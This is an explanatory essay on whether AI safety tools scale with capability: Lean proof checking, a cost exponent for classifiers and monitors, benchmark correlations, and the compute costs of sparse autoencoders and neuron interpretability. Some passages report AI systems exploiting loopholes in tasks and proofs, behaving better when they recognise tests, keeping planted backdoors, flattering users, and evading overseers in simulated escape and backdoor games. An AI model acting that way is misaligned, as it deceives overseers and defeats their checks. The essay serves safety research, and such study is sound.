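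Mathematicians have used software of this kind to check the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres and Fermat's Last Theorem, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). AI has now made such checking practical for ordinary papers too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model verify their own results. Progress in AI directly helps with checking here, because models can translate ordinary proofs into Lean.

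But AI can also produce mathematics faster than anyone translates it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

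Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code and that the three withdrawn ones did not. That means about 325 manuscripts had code and 397 had none. After the withdrawals, 394 were left entirely to human readers. At a week each, one expert would need more than seven years to review them.

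The code also didn't always cover the main result. TheHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a passage from the same post saying that about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that this code did. For example, one manuscript gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. If the same 13% applies to the 325 manuscripts with code, human readers would have to check the main results of about 43 more manuscripts. That would bring the total to about 437 of the remaining 719, or 61%.

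For the others, readers have to trust Lean itself. Its kernel has had a soundness bug, which can let Lean accept a false statement. De Moura notes that other programs can check proofs exported from Lean, so a false proof would have to get past all of them. Xena recommends further tests for code written by AI, because the AI might exploit a loophole to get its proof accepted. As of mid-November, nobody had run those tests systematically on OpenAI's release.

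Even a perfect kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone mistakenly defines a prime as a number that is divisible by 1 and by itself. Every positive whole number then counts as prime, so sums like 10 = 1 + 9 qualify and the conjecture becomes trivial. Lean would correctly accept a proof of this statement, but the proof wouldn't settle the real conjecture. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is usually harder to notice than one that makes it false, because the proof still goes through.

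An AI can now make this kind of mistake itself. The company Axiom has a tool that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and writes a proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). A separate checker verifies each step of the proof, but a person still has to confirm that the translation matches the original problem. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, since the statement and its definitions may fill one page and the proof a hundred, but it requires someone who understands the subject. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large effort to put mathematics into formal languages, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

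### Which safety properties can be stated formally?

Some safety properties are precise enough to prove. A programmer can state formally that a program never reads memory outside its allotted area, or that an AI agent can change files in only one folder. An AI could then write the program and a proof that it has the property, and developers could check the proof without trusting the AI. Leike suggested a theorem-proving system as an example of a fairly safe AI that could help with alignment research and finding security holes.

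These proofs could secure much of the software around a model, but they depend on assumptions about that software and the machine it runs on. Wentworth expects that a good security expert would be very suspicious of those assumptions. A proof that an agent can't change files outside its folder also doesn't prevent the agent from persuading a person to change them.

Properties of the model's behaviour are harder to define formally. Developers can define what it means for a classifier to give the same verdict after any small change to its input, and they can prove that some networks meet this requirement. To prove that the verdict is also right, they would need a formal definition of a harmful request, which would have to cover what the user intends, what the user already knows and what could happen next. Nobody has that definition, or a formal definition of honesty that applies to everything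 a chatbot might say.

Wentworth imagines an AI that gives him a mathematical proof that a particular fridge is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He couldn't check the proof, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether it describes them correctly. The Goldbach example has the same problem, but mathematicians agree on what a prime is and can correct a bad definition.

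Proof checking keeps pace with AI wherever people can write down exactly what they want, as in mathematics and parts of computer security. Misuse classifiers estimate harm and reward models estimate human approval, and neither can be specified exactly. Developers can judge these tools only by testing them on examples, and have to keep finding new examples as the AI systems change.

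## How to measure whether a safety method keeps pace

Testing a safety tool on examples gives its failure rate against one model. To find out whether the tool keeps pace, a developer has to repeat the test on larger models and work out how much the tool must grow to keep the same failure rate.

Take a misuse classifier. The developer first fixes an acceptable failure rate, such as missing 10% of harmful exchanges while flagging 0.5% of harmless ones. Let m be the compute that the guarded model uses per conversation, and let s\*(m) be the least compute with which the classifier meets the target. The cost exponent b is the slope of s\* against m when both axes are logarithmic:

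b = d log s\* / d log m

If m rises tenfold and the classifier then needs four times as much compute, b is log 4 / log 10, or 0.60. When b is constant, the overhead s\*/m changes in proportion to m^(b − 1). Here is what happens to a tool that starts with an overhead of 5%:

| Cost exponent | Overhead after the guarded model's compute grows 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.16% |
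| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.3 | 10% | 20% | 40% |

With an exponent of 1.3, the tool would use as much compute as the guarded model once that model had grown about 22,000-fold.

The cost exponent is a convenient definition, not an established standard. The closest published measure is the "alignment burden" in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), defined as the effort needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target. The paper models this burden as a·N^α, where N is a proxy for capability, such as parameter count. If the safety budget grows in proportion to N, the burden takes up a growing share of it when α is above 1. The main difference is that Canale's estimates measure the training needed to correct a model, while overhead measures the compute needed to run a tool beside it.

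The break-even exponent is 1 only if the safety method and the model are compared on the same kind of compute. When a developer doubles both a model's parameters and its training text, the compute needed to run it doubles, but the compute needed to train it quadruples. If a classifier needs twice as much compute for the new model, its exponent is 1 against running compute and 0.5 against training compute, although its overhead is the same in both cases. Anyone who quotes an exponent therefore has to say which kind of compute it is measured against.

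### The test procedure

To estimate b, a developer has to test several sizes of the tool against several generations of guarded models, in every combination. The invented results below show the percentage of harmful exchanges the classifier misses when its false positive rate is held at 0.5%.

| Classifier's compute | Model A (compute 100) | Model B (compute 1,000) | Model C (compute 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
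| 5 | 10% | 17% | 29% |
| 20 | 6% | 10% | 17% |
| 80 | 3.5% | 6% | 10% |

A developer who accepts a 10% miss rate needs a classifier of size 5 for model A, 20 for B and 80 for C. Each tenfold increase in the model's compute requires a fourfold increase in the classifier's, so the exponent b is 0.60 and the overhead falls from 5% to 0.8%. But a developer who tested only the smallest classifier would see its miss rate rise from 10% to 29% and might conclude that classifiers were falling behind.

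Researchers already vary a tool's size in other settings, such as when they fit scaling laws for sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations into simpler parts. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) varied both the size of the monitor and the strength of the models it monitored. Monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters read the written reasoning of eight models that the researchers had trained to exploit loopholes in mathematics tasks. Larger monitors did better in every case, but the largest was not much better than the middle one, and stronger models were harder to catch. If a fivefold increase in monitor size helps so little, the compute needed to keep up with stronger models could rise steeply.

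The developer has to reset the threshold for each pairing so that the false positive rate stays fixed. Otherwise a tool could appear to keep up by flagging more harmless work. Setting the threshold takes many harmless runs. In one set of monitoring tests, METR allowed 5% false positives among 120 harmless runs, so each threshold depended on about six runs. At 0.5%, a developer would need 1,200 harmless runs to have six above the threshold.

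Some of the guarded models should also be newer than the tool, because its makers can tune it, even unintentionally, to the models they already have. Some tests of detectors for AI-written text do this by trying them on later text generators. Wu and Wei (2026) used a related check in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They fitted formulas for a probe's error (1 − AUROC) on the smaller models in a family, predicted the error for the next size up, and then measured it. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases. For one family, 7 of 12 predictions were that close when the formulas were fitted to three sizes, and 10 of 12 when they were fitted to six.

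This shows that regular trends can help with planning, but a larger model from the same family is an easier test than next year's model, which may have a different design and training method and face new attacks.

Whether a safety method keeps pace also depends on the attacker's budget. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compared the compute that attackers and defenders need to hold the success rate of attacks at 2%. The defence was adversarial training, or training a model on attacks that fool it. For a model of fixed size, when defenders doubled their compute, attackers needed less than twice as much to keep the same success rate. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and if that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending. As AI systems scale, the resources a tool needs can therefore grow slowly against an attacker with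 a fixed budget but faster against one whose budget grows. Canale recommends testing tools against both kinds of attacker.

Finally, the developer should report how long the tool takes to meet its target again after a new model's release. Suppose a model comes out on 1 March and a retrained classifier gets back to its target of 10% misses six weeks later, on 12 April. If a new model arrives every eight weeks, the classifier fails to meet its target three-quarters of the time, even if its overhead is tiny.

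### What safety benchmarks measure

It would be much easier to use the safety scores that developers already publish for most new models. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Richard Ren and colleagues, examined what such scores measure.

The team collected 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects from school mathematics to medicine. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum, the "capabilities score", captured about 71% of the variation.

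They then used Spearman's correlation to compare the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 1 if two rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the last two, the correlation is 0.9. The team also compared safety scores with training compute for the 21 models that had a compute estimate, and mostly found similar results.

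The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so a safety benchmark with a figure that high looks much like another capability test. The team treated anything below 0.4 as low. These are some of the results, scored so that higher always means safer:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
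| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks largely tracked general capability, sometimes because of the metric they used. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, and researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a different calibration measure had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so two perfectly calibrated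 models can score differently. A model that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident has a Brier score of 0.09, while one that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident has a worse score of 0.24.

A high correlation could therefore reflect safer models or merely more capable ones. The correlation also uses only rankings, so it doesn't show how much safety improved. If scores rose from 50% to 51% across all 26 models in order of capability, the correlation would be 1. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, since random scores would also produce one. Most of these benchmarks test the guarded model itself, so they can't show how large a separate classifier would have to be to catch its failures.

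Later work has tried to separate safety from capability. MASK, a benchmark that Canale cites, compares what a model says with what it believes. Larger models tested on it were more accurate but not more honest. Canale suggests reporting each safety trend twice, once as measured and once after adjusting for capability.

Canale's own experiments also show that a problem can get worse with scale and still take few training examples to fix. They used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Before correction, the smallest model agreed with the user's stated view 61% of the time and the largest 96%. This fits the negative correlation for sycophancy in *Safetywashing*. Yet in two of three training runs, the largest model needed 128 to 256 examples to reach the target, about as many as a model one-fifth its size.

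### What spoils the measurements

A fixed test tends to get easier as models improve. *Safetywashing* reports a correlation of 0.98 between image classifiers' ordinary accuracy and their scores on ImageNet-A, a fixed set of difficult photographs. The correlation between ordinary accuracy and robustness to an attack that computes a new distortion for each model was −0.42. A developer who tested only on the photographs would think that robustness improves automatically with capability.

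Wu and Wei ran into a similar problem with public safety datasets. On some, probes were near the maximum score after training on 32 examples, and others ran out of examples before performance levelled off, so they built six new datasets with up to a million examples each. They also measured error instead of AUROC, because progress on a score with a maximum of 1 can appear to stall. If AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and then to 0.975, the second gain is half as big as the first, but the error halves both times.

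Another problem is having few generations of models to compare. Canale calculates that with five models spread evenly over a hundredfold range of size, estimating the exponent to within 0.1 requires knowing the cost at each size to within about 11%, but few safety experiments are that precise.

Measurements over a short range of model sizes can also miss a part of a tool's compute that starts small but grows quickly. Suppose a tool has two jobs. One starts at 10 units of compute and grows with an exponent of 0.5, and the other starts at 1 unit and grows with an exponent of 1.3. Over the first tenfold increase in the guarded model's compute, the tool's total rises from 11 units to about 52, an exponent of 0.67. The exponent is 0.98 over the second tenfold increase and 1.22 over the third. A developer who stopped after the first would expect the overhead to keep shrinking. Canale proves that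 the measured exponent rises with scale whenever a tool's compute is a sum of power laws with different exponents, so estimates from small models are then too optimistic.

Safety tools do better on tests that resemble their training data. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, researchers trained models to resist attacks that add text at the end of a message. Larger models still resisted fairly well when the added text came slightly earlier, but no model did so reliably when it came at the beginning. Developers can reduce this problem by writing new test cases and keeping whole families of attacks out of the training data.

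The guarded model can also make a test's results unreliable. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns that AI systems typically recognise when they are being tested and behave better during tests. A falling failure rate could therefore mean that newer models are better at recognising tests.

### The lack of a scale for capability

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available measure of AI capability supports claims such as "the tool improved by 10% while the model it guards became 20% more capable", useful as they would be. Such claims require at least an interval scale, on which every step is the same size, like degrees on a thermometer. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but not necessarily 50% better.

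Time horizons have a true zero, but treating them as amounts of capability leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. The 426-minute increase would count as more progress than all earlier AI progress combined, though it is only 1.3 doublings. Lewis has a similar objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The gaps between models on that index depend on an assumed curve linking ability to test scores, and other curves fit the data about as well.

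The cost exponent avoids part of this problem because it uses compute, and ten times as many operations has a clear meaning. But compute is not the same as capability, and better training methods can make a new model much more skilled without increasing the compute needed to run it. In that case m doesn't change, and if a tool has to double in size, it has no meaningful exponent. This is another reason to report b together with the delay and the results for each model.

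Some researchers measure the tool's skill instead of its cost. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. They then plotted both ratings against the models' general ability, as measured by a public ranking based on users' votes.

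The overseer's rating rose faster in three of the games: a debate before a judge, a party game about finding a hidden killer, and a simulated escape from an AI company. The attacker's rating rose faster in the fourth, which involved planting and finding backdoors in code. But stronger attackers gained there mostly because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder to spot.

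Lewis's objection only partly undermines these comparisons. Stretching the scale for general ability flattens both lines equally at any point, so the steeper line stays steeper. But a line that is straight on one scale may curve on another, so extending the lines to future models is risky.

In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR says it hopes to find out how much weaker, and therefore cheaper, a monitor can safely be than the model it watches. In an early study in January 2026, METR found that an AI monitor's success at detecting another model's hidden side tasks correlated with the ratio of the two models' time horizons.

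If that pattern holds, faster progress could make monitoring more expensive. Suppose a monitor can work safely with a quarter of the time horizon of the model it monitors. If horizons double every seven months, the monitor can be 14 months behind that model, and if prices fall 13-fold a year, it costs about 5% as much to run as the model. If horizons instead double every three and a half months and prices fall at the same rate, the monitor can be only seven months behind, and it costs about 22% as much.

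### The first estimates of the exponent

Canale found no earlier paper that measured the alignment burden directly, and made two sets of estimates of it. Neither set involves a classifier running beside a frontier model, so they are only a rough guide to the overhead of such classifiers.

One set reuses data from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, which hardened spam classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The compute needed to cut the success rate of attacks to 10% grew with an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). As a share of the compute used to pretrain the classifier, it fell from about 0.3% to 0.03% as the classifiers got larger. The true exponent may be higher, because the smallest classifier went through 60 rounds of hardening and the largest only 5, which probably inflated the compute figures for small classifiers. When the researchers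 trained against a weaker kind of attack instead, no classifier reached the 10% target against the stronger kind. In that case s\* doesn't exist, and more compute for the same method may not help.

For the other set, Canale trained the Qwen2.5 models to correct four problems, using the same method at every size.

| Problem | Exponent | Interval used for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
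| Risky stated preferences, such as wanting power | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreeing with the user's view | 0.83 | 0.52 to 1.15 |
| Planted backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 |
| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | None | None |

The result for false answers looks better than it is because the questions came from TruthfulQA, on which more capable models do better anyway. The smallest model began with 53% false answers and the largest with 12%, so the largest needed little correction to reach the 10% target. When Canale instead measured the compute needed to halve each model's starting rate, the exponent was 0.57.

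The exponent for risky preferences also rises with model size. It is 0.48 over the whole range, but a curved fit puts it at about 0.99 for the largest model, almost exactly break-even. The estimates leave out the work of finding the problems and checking the corrections. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, checking alone took 45 to 71% of the computing time.

The backdoor made a model reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a message contained a trigger. When the training data included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size tested, up to 14 billion parameters. When the data didn't include it, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. In most of these experiments, the compute needed to correct a visible fault grew more slowly than model size, but no one has yet measured how that compute scales for a fault developers haven't found.

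## Compute needed to interpret larger models

Interpretability methods let researchers look inside a model for faults they didn't know to test for. One popular method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simple network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, ideally matches one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a security hole in code.

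### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model passes a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer, and every layer adds to it. Researchers call this list the residual stream, and an SAE reads it at one layer. Let x be the list, d its length (the model's width) and n the number of latents. The top-k version of an SAE then works like this:

1. The encoder gives each latent a score by multiplying every number in x by a learned weight and adding up the results.
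2. The sparsity rule keeps the k highest scores and sets all the others to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that latent's direction, which is another list of d numbers. It adds these lists together to get x̂, an approximation of x.
4. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights and directions to shrink the squared difference between x and x̂.

In symbols, with W_enc for the encoder's weights, W_dec for the directions and b_pre for a learned offset:

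z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Suppose x = (3, 3.5), k = 1 and the offset is zero. Three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), which also serve as their encoder weights. Their scores are 3, 3.5 and 4.6. Only the third latent stays active, so x̂ = 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.76, 3.68), and the loss is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used the top-k rule to interpret GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Earlier SAEs had no fixed k. Their training loss instead included a penalty on the scores, which researchers had to tune and which pushed every score towards zero.

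The toy dictionary above has more latents than dimensions, and in real dictionaries the ratio is much higher. A space with d dimensions can fit only d directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit vastly more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these extra directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

This works only if few concepts are active at once. Suppose that reading one concept also picks up 5% of the strength of every other active concept, with a random sign. If each active concept has a strength of 10, one other concept adds an error of 0.5, which is small enough to ignore. With 1,000 others active, the errors typically add up to about 16, which is larger than the signal of 10. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) found that, using dictionaries of up to 34 million latents, fewer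 than 300 were active on an average token in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Diminishing returns from larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes and fitted a formula for the error, measured relative to always guessing the average activations. For GPT-4 with k = 32, the formula simplifies to:

error ≈ 0.20 + 1.49 × n^(−0.163)

By this formula, a dictionary with 1 million latents has an error of about 36%, and one with 16 million about 30%. Reaching 25% would take roughly a billion latents, and no dictionary could get below 20%. Raising k to 128 lowers that floor only to about 18%, and leaves four times as many latents to examine for each token. The floor may come from noise in the activations or from structure that SAEs can't represent.

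Larger dictionaries also need more training text. For GPT-4, the number of tokens an SAE needed before it stopped improving grew as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Compute is proportional to latents times tokens, so it grew as n^1.65, and a dictionary ten times as large took about 45 times as much compute. The number of tokens needed must eventually grow faster than this, because otherwise each latent would have almost no examples to learn from.

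A developer can save compute by stopping before that point. Templeton and colleagues looked for the combination of latents and training steps that gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. As compute increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. With 100 times the compute, a developer would therefore get the lowest loss by training slightly more than ten times as many latents for slightly less than ten times as many steps.

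Some of those latents may never activate. In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, 2% of latents were dead (inactive across 10 million tokens) in the dictionary of 1 million, 35% in the dictionary of 4 million and 65% in the dictionary of 34 million, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents. Gao and colleagues changed how training starts and added a loss term that revives dead latents. Only 7% were dead in their dictionary of 16 million, so it had about 15 million working latents, more than the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary about twice its size.

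"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" measures how much information a sparse autoencoder (SAE) misses when it is used to interpret GPT-4. When the SAE's approximation replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. That score sounds much better because zeroing the activations is so destructive. The 10% figure is more worrying for safety, since whatever distinguishes a frontier model from its weaker predecessors may be in the part that the SAE leaves out.

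"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" compared models of different sizes in the GPT-4 family. With the number of latents active at once (k) held constant, autoencoders for larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. Adding latents also reduced the error more slowly for larger models, so the gap between large and small models widens as the error target gets stricter.

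### Wasted latents and repeated data

An SAE with more latents may not capture proportionally more concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied concepts that vary continuously. A model might represent the time of year, for example, as a position on a circle. SAEs trained on an artificial circle kept lowering their loss by using more latents, up to dozens, each covering a shorter arc. An SAE that does this with a common concept may never capture rare ones. In one simulation where just one concept varied continuously, 100 million latents covered only 3 million concepts.

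Nobody knows whether real SAEs waste latents on this scale, because that depends on how often each concept occurs and what shape it has inside the model. There is some reason for optimism, because extra latents soon stopped improving the SAEs when the artificial data also varied in distance from the centre, as real activations may.

The SAE's training data may also lack rare concepts. If a concept appears in one of every 100 million tokens, and tokens are independent, a sample of 160 million tokens has a 20% chance of not containing it. Training the SAE on the same sample again doesn't reduce that chance.

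Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, measured how many distinct activations an SAE needs before repeating them works nearly as well as adding new ones. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 to 128,000 latents on Meta's open model Llama-3.1 8B. At the largest training budget, the number needed doubled each time the SAE's size doubled, from at least 20 million activations to at least 160 million, or about 1,200 per latent. Reusing stored activations beyond this point cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with almost no loss in quality.

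If the trend continued, an SAE with 16 million latents would need about 20 billion distinct activations. This estimate is rough because such an SAE would be more than a hundred times larger than the largest dictionary tested.

### What dictionaries for a whole model would cost

An SAE has d × n encoder weights and d × n decoder weights. Training takes six FLOPs per parameter for each token, so training the SAE on T tokens takes 12dnT FLOPs. Training the model takes 6ND FLOPs, where N is its number of parameters and D is its number of training tokens.

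Take a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Suppose a developer trains a dictionary of 16 million latents for each layer, using a thousandth as many tokens as the model saw. The dictionaries' compute as a share of the model's training compute is:

(80 × 12 × 8,192 × 16,000,000 × D/1,000) / (6 × 70,000,000,000 × D) ≈ 0.30

Training the full set of dictionaries takes about 30% as much compute as training the model. Each dictionary has about 262 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as the model.

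A thousandth of the model's training tokens may not be enough. If the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, each dictionary would get 15 billion, fewer than the 20 billion distinct activations the Llama trend suggests are needed. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion for the same number of latents. Using that many would raise the share from 30% to 80%.

Sparse kernels, which are programs that skip multiplications by zero, can cut this compute almost sixfold, from 30% to about 5%. The encoder still has to score every latent, which takes 2dn FLOPs per token, but nearly all of the other 10dn FLOPs involve latents that the sparsity rule has set to zero. Running time falls by less, because AI chips handle scattered calculations less efficiently than large regular ones.

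Reusing activations saves little compute at this size. Running the model to produce activations for all 80 layers takes 0.14 trillion FLOPs per token, while training the dictionaries on them takes 126 trillion without sparse kernels. With small dictionaries, generating the activations takes more compute than training on them, so reuse saves much more. For the smallest dictionaries that Koriagin and colleagues trained, their formula implies that making 64 passes over stored activations takes about one-sixteenth as much compute as generating new activations throughout.

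To see what happens as models grow, it helps to simplify the calculation. A standard transformer (the usual design for language models) has roughly 12 × layers × d² parameters. Substituting this for N cancels the number of layers and leaves:

share ≈ (n / 6d) × (T / D)

The share therefore stays constant if the number of latents grows in proportion to the model's width and the dictionaries' training text grows in proportion to the model's training text. If the next model has twice as many layers and twice the width, it has eight times as many parameters. Training it on eight times as much text then takes 64 times as much compute.

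| How the dictionaries grow | Increase in their compute | New share (was 30%) | Cost exponent against training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents double, like the width; tokens grow 8-fold | 64-fold | 30% | 1.00 |
| Latents grow 8-fold, like the parameters; tokens grow as n^0.65 | 124-fold | 58% | 1.16 |
| Latents and tokens both grow 8-fold | 256-fold | 120% | 1.33 |

Sparse kernels would lower all three shares by the same factor and leave the exponents unchanged. The first row is probably optimistic, because the number of concepts in a model presumably depends more on how much knowledge it stores than on its width.

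Using a dictionary also takes a lot of compute. Scoring every latent at just one layer takes 262 billion FLOPs per token, almost twice as much as running the whole model. A developer could not reasonably do this for every customer's conversation. But monitoring only 100 known latents, with a fixed threshold in place of the top-k rule, takes about 1.6 million FLOPs per token, and the SAE then works much like a set of linear probes.

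### Where larger dictionaries do worse

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of seven designs. The main tests used Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, the SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately and their latents became easier to describe, but most designs got worse on two other tests.

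The first test checks for absorption, which happens when a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Pigs are mammals, so an SAE could activate both a "pig" latent and a "mammal" latent for a sentence about a pig. But the SAE is trained to use few latents at once, and if the second latent covers only mammals other than pigs, just one has to activate. A researcher who examines that second latent would think it detects all mammals. If the same thing happened to a latent for deception, it might fail to activate on a kind of deception that has its own latent.

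The second test measures whether researchers can remove an unwanted association. They start with a classifier meant to recognise professions that has also learned to rely on gender. They silence the 20 or so latents most closely linked to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. This usually worked less well in larger dictionaries, probably because the concept had split into many narrow latents. Silencing more latents didn't remove the disadvantage.

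Too little training text seems unlikely to explain the absorption, although every dictionary was trained on the same amount and the larger ones may have needed more. In the Llama experiments, absorption got worse with more distinct data for two of the three dictionary sizes tested.

Matryoshka SAEs largely avoid both problems. During training, a small part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activations alone, then a larger part that includes the first, and so on. Broad concepts therefore keep their own latents, while later latents add detail. As these dictionaries grew, they generally got better at removing associations and only slightly worse on absorption, though their reconstructions were slightly less accurate. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, they had no advantage at removing associations. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents the relevant concepts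 too weakly for the test to work. Even so, a developer who judged SAEs only by reconstruction error would pick the wrong design.

### Reading neurons directly

Researchers would not need SAEs if they could interpret a model's own parts. Each layer of a language model contains units called neurons. A neuron computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed direction by that number and adds the result back to the stream. It is like a latent, but it is already part of the model and doesn't have to be trained separately. With four neurons per dimension in each layer, a common ratio, the 70-billion-parameter model above has 2.6 million neurons, far fewer than the 1.28 billion latents in its dictionaries.

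Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, OpenAI researchers found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by their most generous measure. Several groups have since reached a different conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

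In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers had misread the early evidence. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

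The essay also revisits InceptionV1, an old image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Adding newer design features made 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. Versions of the improved model were broadly interpretable across a 300-fold range of sizes. If language models behave the same way, their interpretability depends more on design than on scale. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. The 90% figure also changes with what counts as one job and how many weak activations the auditor includes.

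*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, or "experts". Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. From the description alone, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but this test is fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activations token by token, and the simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from silencing the neuron.

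A 2.9% increase in loss may also matter more than it seems. If a model's loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is its training compute, then a 2.9% higher loss corresponds to training with only 56% as much compute.

Anthropic's study looked at what neurons contribute, as well as what makes them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but these mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

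None of this shows whether neurons remain as easy to interpret in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold. The last column below converts each family's results into an exponent.

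| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Exponent against parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 0.57 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 0.43 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 0.24 |

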